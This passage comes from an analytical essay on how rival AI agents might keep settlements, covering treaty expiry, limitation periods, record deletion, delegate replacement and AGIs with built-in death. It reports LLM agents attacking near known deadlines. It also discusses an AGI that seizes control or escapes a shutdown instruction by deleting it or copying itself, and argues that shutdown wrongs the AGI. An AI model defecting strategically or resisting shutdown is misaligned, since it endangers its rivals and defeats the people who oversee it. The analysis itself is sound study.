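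A known end date is also dangerous if nobody can punish what happens just before it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) paired AI agents running on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet or Gemini. Each round, the agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. When they did not know how many rounds there would be, 65% of games ended in an attack. When they knew there would be ten, all 80 games did, after an average of 1.7 peaceful rounds. An agent that expects an attack in round ten has reason to attack in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

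Smaller models may not reason this way. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated less overall when the game had a known end, but it did not work backwards from the last round. Even smaller models did not respond to the known end. More capable agents could therefore be more dangerous near a deadline.

Chupilkin's games ended after the last round, but permanent rivals would still face each other after a treaty expired, so either could use the next treaty to punish a breach made late in the previous one. The danger of a late breach is greatest if the expiry date also cancels responsibility for breaches, as a ruler's death does under leader-specific punishment. A settlement could avoid this by letting its terms expire while claims for compensation survive.

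A deadline can also change an agent's behavior in ways that are hard to predict. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of nuclear powers in simulated crises. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. There were only 21 games, and the scenarios differed in other ways too. Still, a rival that had dealt with GPT-5.2 only when no deadline was near could badly misjudge how it would act when a treaty was about to expire.

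An uncertain end date doesn't help if the end is likely to come soon. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma had a set chance of being the last. As that chance rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini became less likely to cooperate again after a betrayal, and at 75% it always defected. OpenAI's model became more likely to cooperate again over the same 10% to 25% range, so the same rule could affect two rivals in opposite ways.

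### Limits on the use of the past

A limitation period is a time limit on bringing a claim. In English law, for example, people generally have six years to sue over a broken contract. The limit stops old wrongs from leading to new punishments, much as a culprit's death can. Unlike an amnesty, which usually covers one past conflict, a limitation period covers every future breach.

A short time limit on claims weakens deterrence when breaches are hard to detect. Suppose a cheat gains 1, a successful claim takes 2 from the cheat, and the victim has a 20% chance each year of discovering the breach. With a two-year limit, the chance of discovery in time is 36%, so the cheat expects to lose 0.72, which is less than the gain. With a six-year limit, the chance is 74% and the expected loss is 1.48, which is enough to deter cheating. A permanent agent loses little by hiding a breach and waiting for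 the limit to expire. When a breach is deliberately concealed, English law starts the time limit only once the victim discovers it or reasonably could have. That restores deterrence, but a well-hidden breach can then cause a dispute decades later.

Time limits can also keep a quarrel going, because anyone with a dormant claim has to press it before it lapses. In the nineteenth century the Rio Grande shifted and moved a tract called the Chamizal from the Mexican side of the river to the American side. The United States argued before an arbitration commission that long possession had given it ownership. The commission rejected this argument in 1911, partly because Mexico had kept protesting, which gave other governments a reason to keep protesting over their own claims. The two countries divided the land by treaty in 1963.

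Rivals could go further and seal or delete their records, but those who can't see a record may fall back on prejudice. The economist Amanda Agan and the legal scholar Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after new laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Employers who had asked about records called white applicants back 7% more often than similar black applicants before the change, and 43% more often afterwards. A rival that has lost the record of another's good conduct may likewise judge the other by general suspicion.

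The owner of an AI agent can choose exactly what it remembers. Liu and colleagues restored cooperation by replacing most of a bad history with invented records of good conduct, but an agent with that history would be easy to exploit. In Payne's simulation, the models' memory of old events faded unless the other side had gone far beyond what it said it would do. This imitates human memory but would be a poor rule for keeping peace, because a betrayal stays in memory after the good conduct before it has faded.

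A better rule, close to how the Athenian amnesty worked in practice, might let an agent consider old breaches when deciding how far to trust a rival, but not punish the rival for them. Inspectors could test whether the rule was working for an AI agent by running the agent many times with and without the record of those breaches, and checking whether it punished its rival more often when it had the record. The test would miss anything the agent had already learned from the record in training.

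### A new negotiator for the same principal

A principal, the party a negotiator represents, can stay in place and send a new negotiator. This imitates the way a successor eases a quarrel they are not to blame for.

In May 1939 Stalin replaced his foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, with Molotov. Litvinov was Jewish and had long sought an alliance with Britain and France against Germany. Hitler later told his generals that the dismissal had convinced him that Soviet policy was changing, and the two governments signed a non-aggression pact in August. But Soviet talks with Britain and France continued until August, so Stalin may only have been keeping his options open.

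Whether a rival should believe a new delegate depends on how often a principal would send one even if it were no more willing to settle. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is now willing to settle, and that A would certainly replace its delegate if it were willing. If an unwilling A would replace its delegate only 10% of the time, the replacement raises B's estimate to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%. If an unwilling A would always replace its delegate, B's estimate stays at 30%.

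Stalin's dismissal of Litvinov was informative because it damaged his other option, an alliance with the West. An AI principal could switch to a new delegate in seconds and lose almost nothing by it, so a rival would learn very little from the switch alone. The switch would be more convincing if the new delegate had authority that the principal could not quickly withdraw, or if the rival could read the delegate's instructions. The principal should also be careful about handing over old records, which misled some models in the experiments by Menon and colleagues.

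A new delegate can also drop a rash demand. If A's delegate has vowed to accept nothing less than 55 and A would rather have 50 than fight, A can replace the delegate and settle. But a rival who knows this will not take the vow seriously. Being able to replace delegates easily therefore reduces the danger of reckless commitments, but it also makes firm commitments less useful to the principal.

Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* models a different problem, which elected governments face. The government that signs an agreement may lose office, and its successor may not honour the deal. If an agreement directly binds a permanent principal, a change of delegate need not raise this doubt.

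### Agents built to die

Developers could build an AGI that ages and stops, instead of copying the effects of death one at a time. Gibson (2023) considers whether they should in *Synthesizing Methuselah*. The AGI would contain an instruction to shut down irreversibly after a set time, after a certain number of operations, or at an arbitrary point.

Gibson argues that building death into an AGI is prudent because people have often been rid of a tyrant only when the tyrant died. If an AGI seized control and every other safeguard failed, its death might still end its rule. He admits that the AGI might remove the shutdown instruction, copy itself or build an immortal successor. He suggests making the shutdown point undetectable, which would also prevent a rush to cheat in a known final year.

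Gibson's moral objection assumes that the AGI matters as much as a person. Designing it to die would then be like altering an embryo so that the child lives 40 years instead of 80. Gibson thinks it would be worse, because the AGI would otherwise never have to die of old age. He considers whether an endless life might be boring or aimless, but doubts that an AGI would share these human weaknesses. He concludes that the benefits, which would go mainly to people, do not justify the harm to the AGI.

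One reply is that a mortal AGI might be a different being from the immortal one developers could have built instead, in which case nobody has lost any years of life. Gibson thinks adding a shutdown instruction is more like changing one being's traits, but accepts that this is uncertain. The objection also doesn't apply to agents that lack moral status, which developers could retire as they retire software.

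A successor with the same goals and records changes little for rivals, but one with different goals is an unfamiliar opponent and brings the risks of the turnover trap. Somebody also has to choose the successor, and that person or institution may then be the real party to the settlement.

### What rivals could check and would accept

A rule is of little use if one side can secretly ignore it, and some of these rules are much easier to check than others.

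| Device | What it copies | Could a rival check it? | Who would resist it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A successor revising old terms | Yes, though not whether the other side will negotiate in good faith | The side that expects to grow weaker |
| Limitation period | Punishments ending with the culprit | Yes, if all claims are public | The side with old claims it still wants to press |
| Deleted records | Forgetting | No, because a hidden copy could survive | The side whose records prove its case |
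| New delegate | A successor who is not to blame | The delegate's authority, but not the principal's aims | Probably neither side, if replacement is cheap |
| Built-in death | All of these, if the successor really differs | Only if inspectors could find every copy | The side whose agent would stop first |

An expiry date is easy to check but may be hard to agree on. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it makes a treaty costly to leave. By the same reasoning, its rival will want the terms to be permanent.

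Whether the weaker side should insist on permanence depends on how far power will shift. If A's chance of winning in the earlier equal-split example will rise from 50% to 58%, war will be worth only 48 to A, so permanent terms will hold and B will keep its 50. A review would leave B with 42, so B should refuse one. If A's chance will rise to 62%, permanent terms will lead to a war worth 52 to A and 28 to B. A review would give them 62 and 38, so both should want one.

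Agreement is also easier when neither side knows who will grow stronger, because each can see the review as insurance. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, finds that states make more use of agreements of limited duration when the future is less certain and when they dislike risk. Rivals should likewise find it easiest to accept limitation periods before either has a claim to lose.

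Built-in death would be the hardest to agree on. If A's agent will stop in ten years and B's in twenty, B has reason to wait for A's agent to have a weaker successor instead of making concessions now. Stopping both agents on the same day would avoid this, but each side would then face an untested newcomer while its own agent was still inexperienced.
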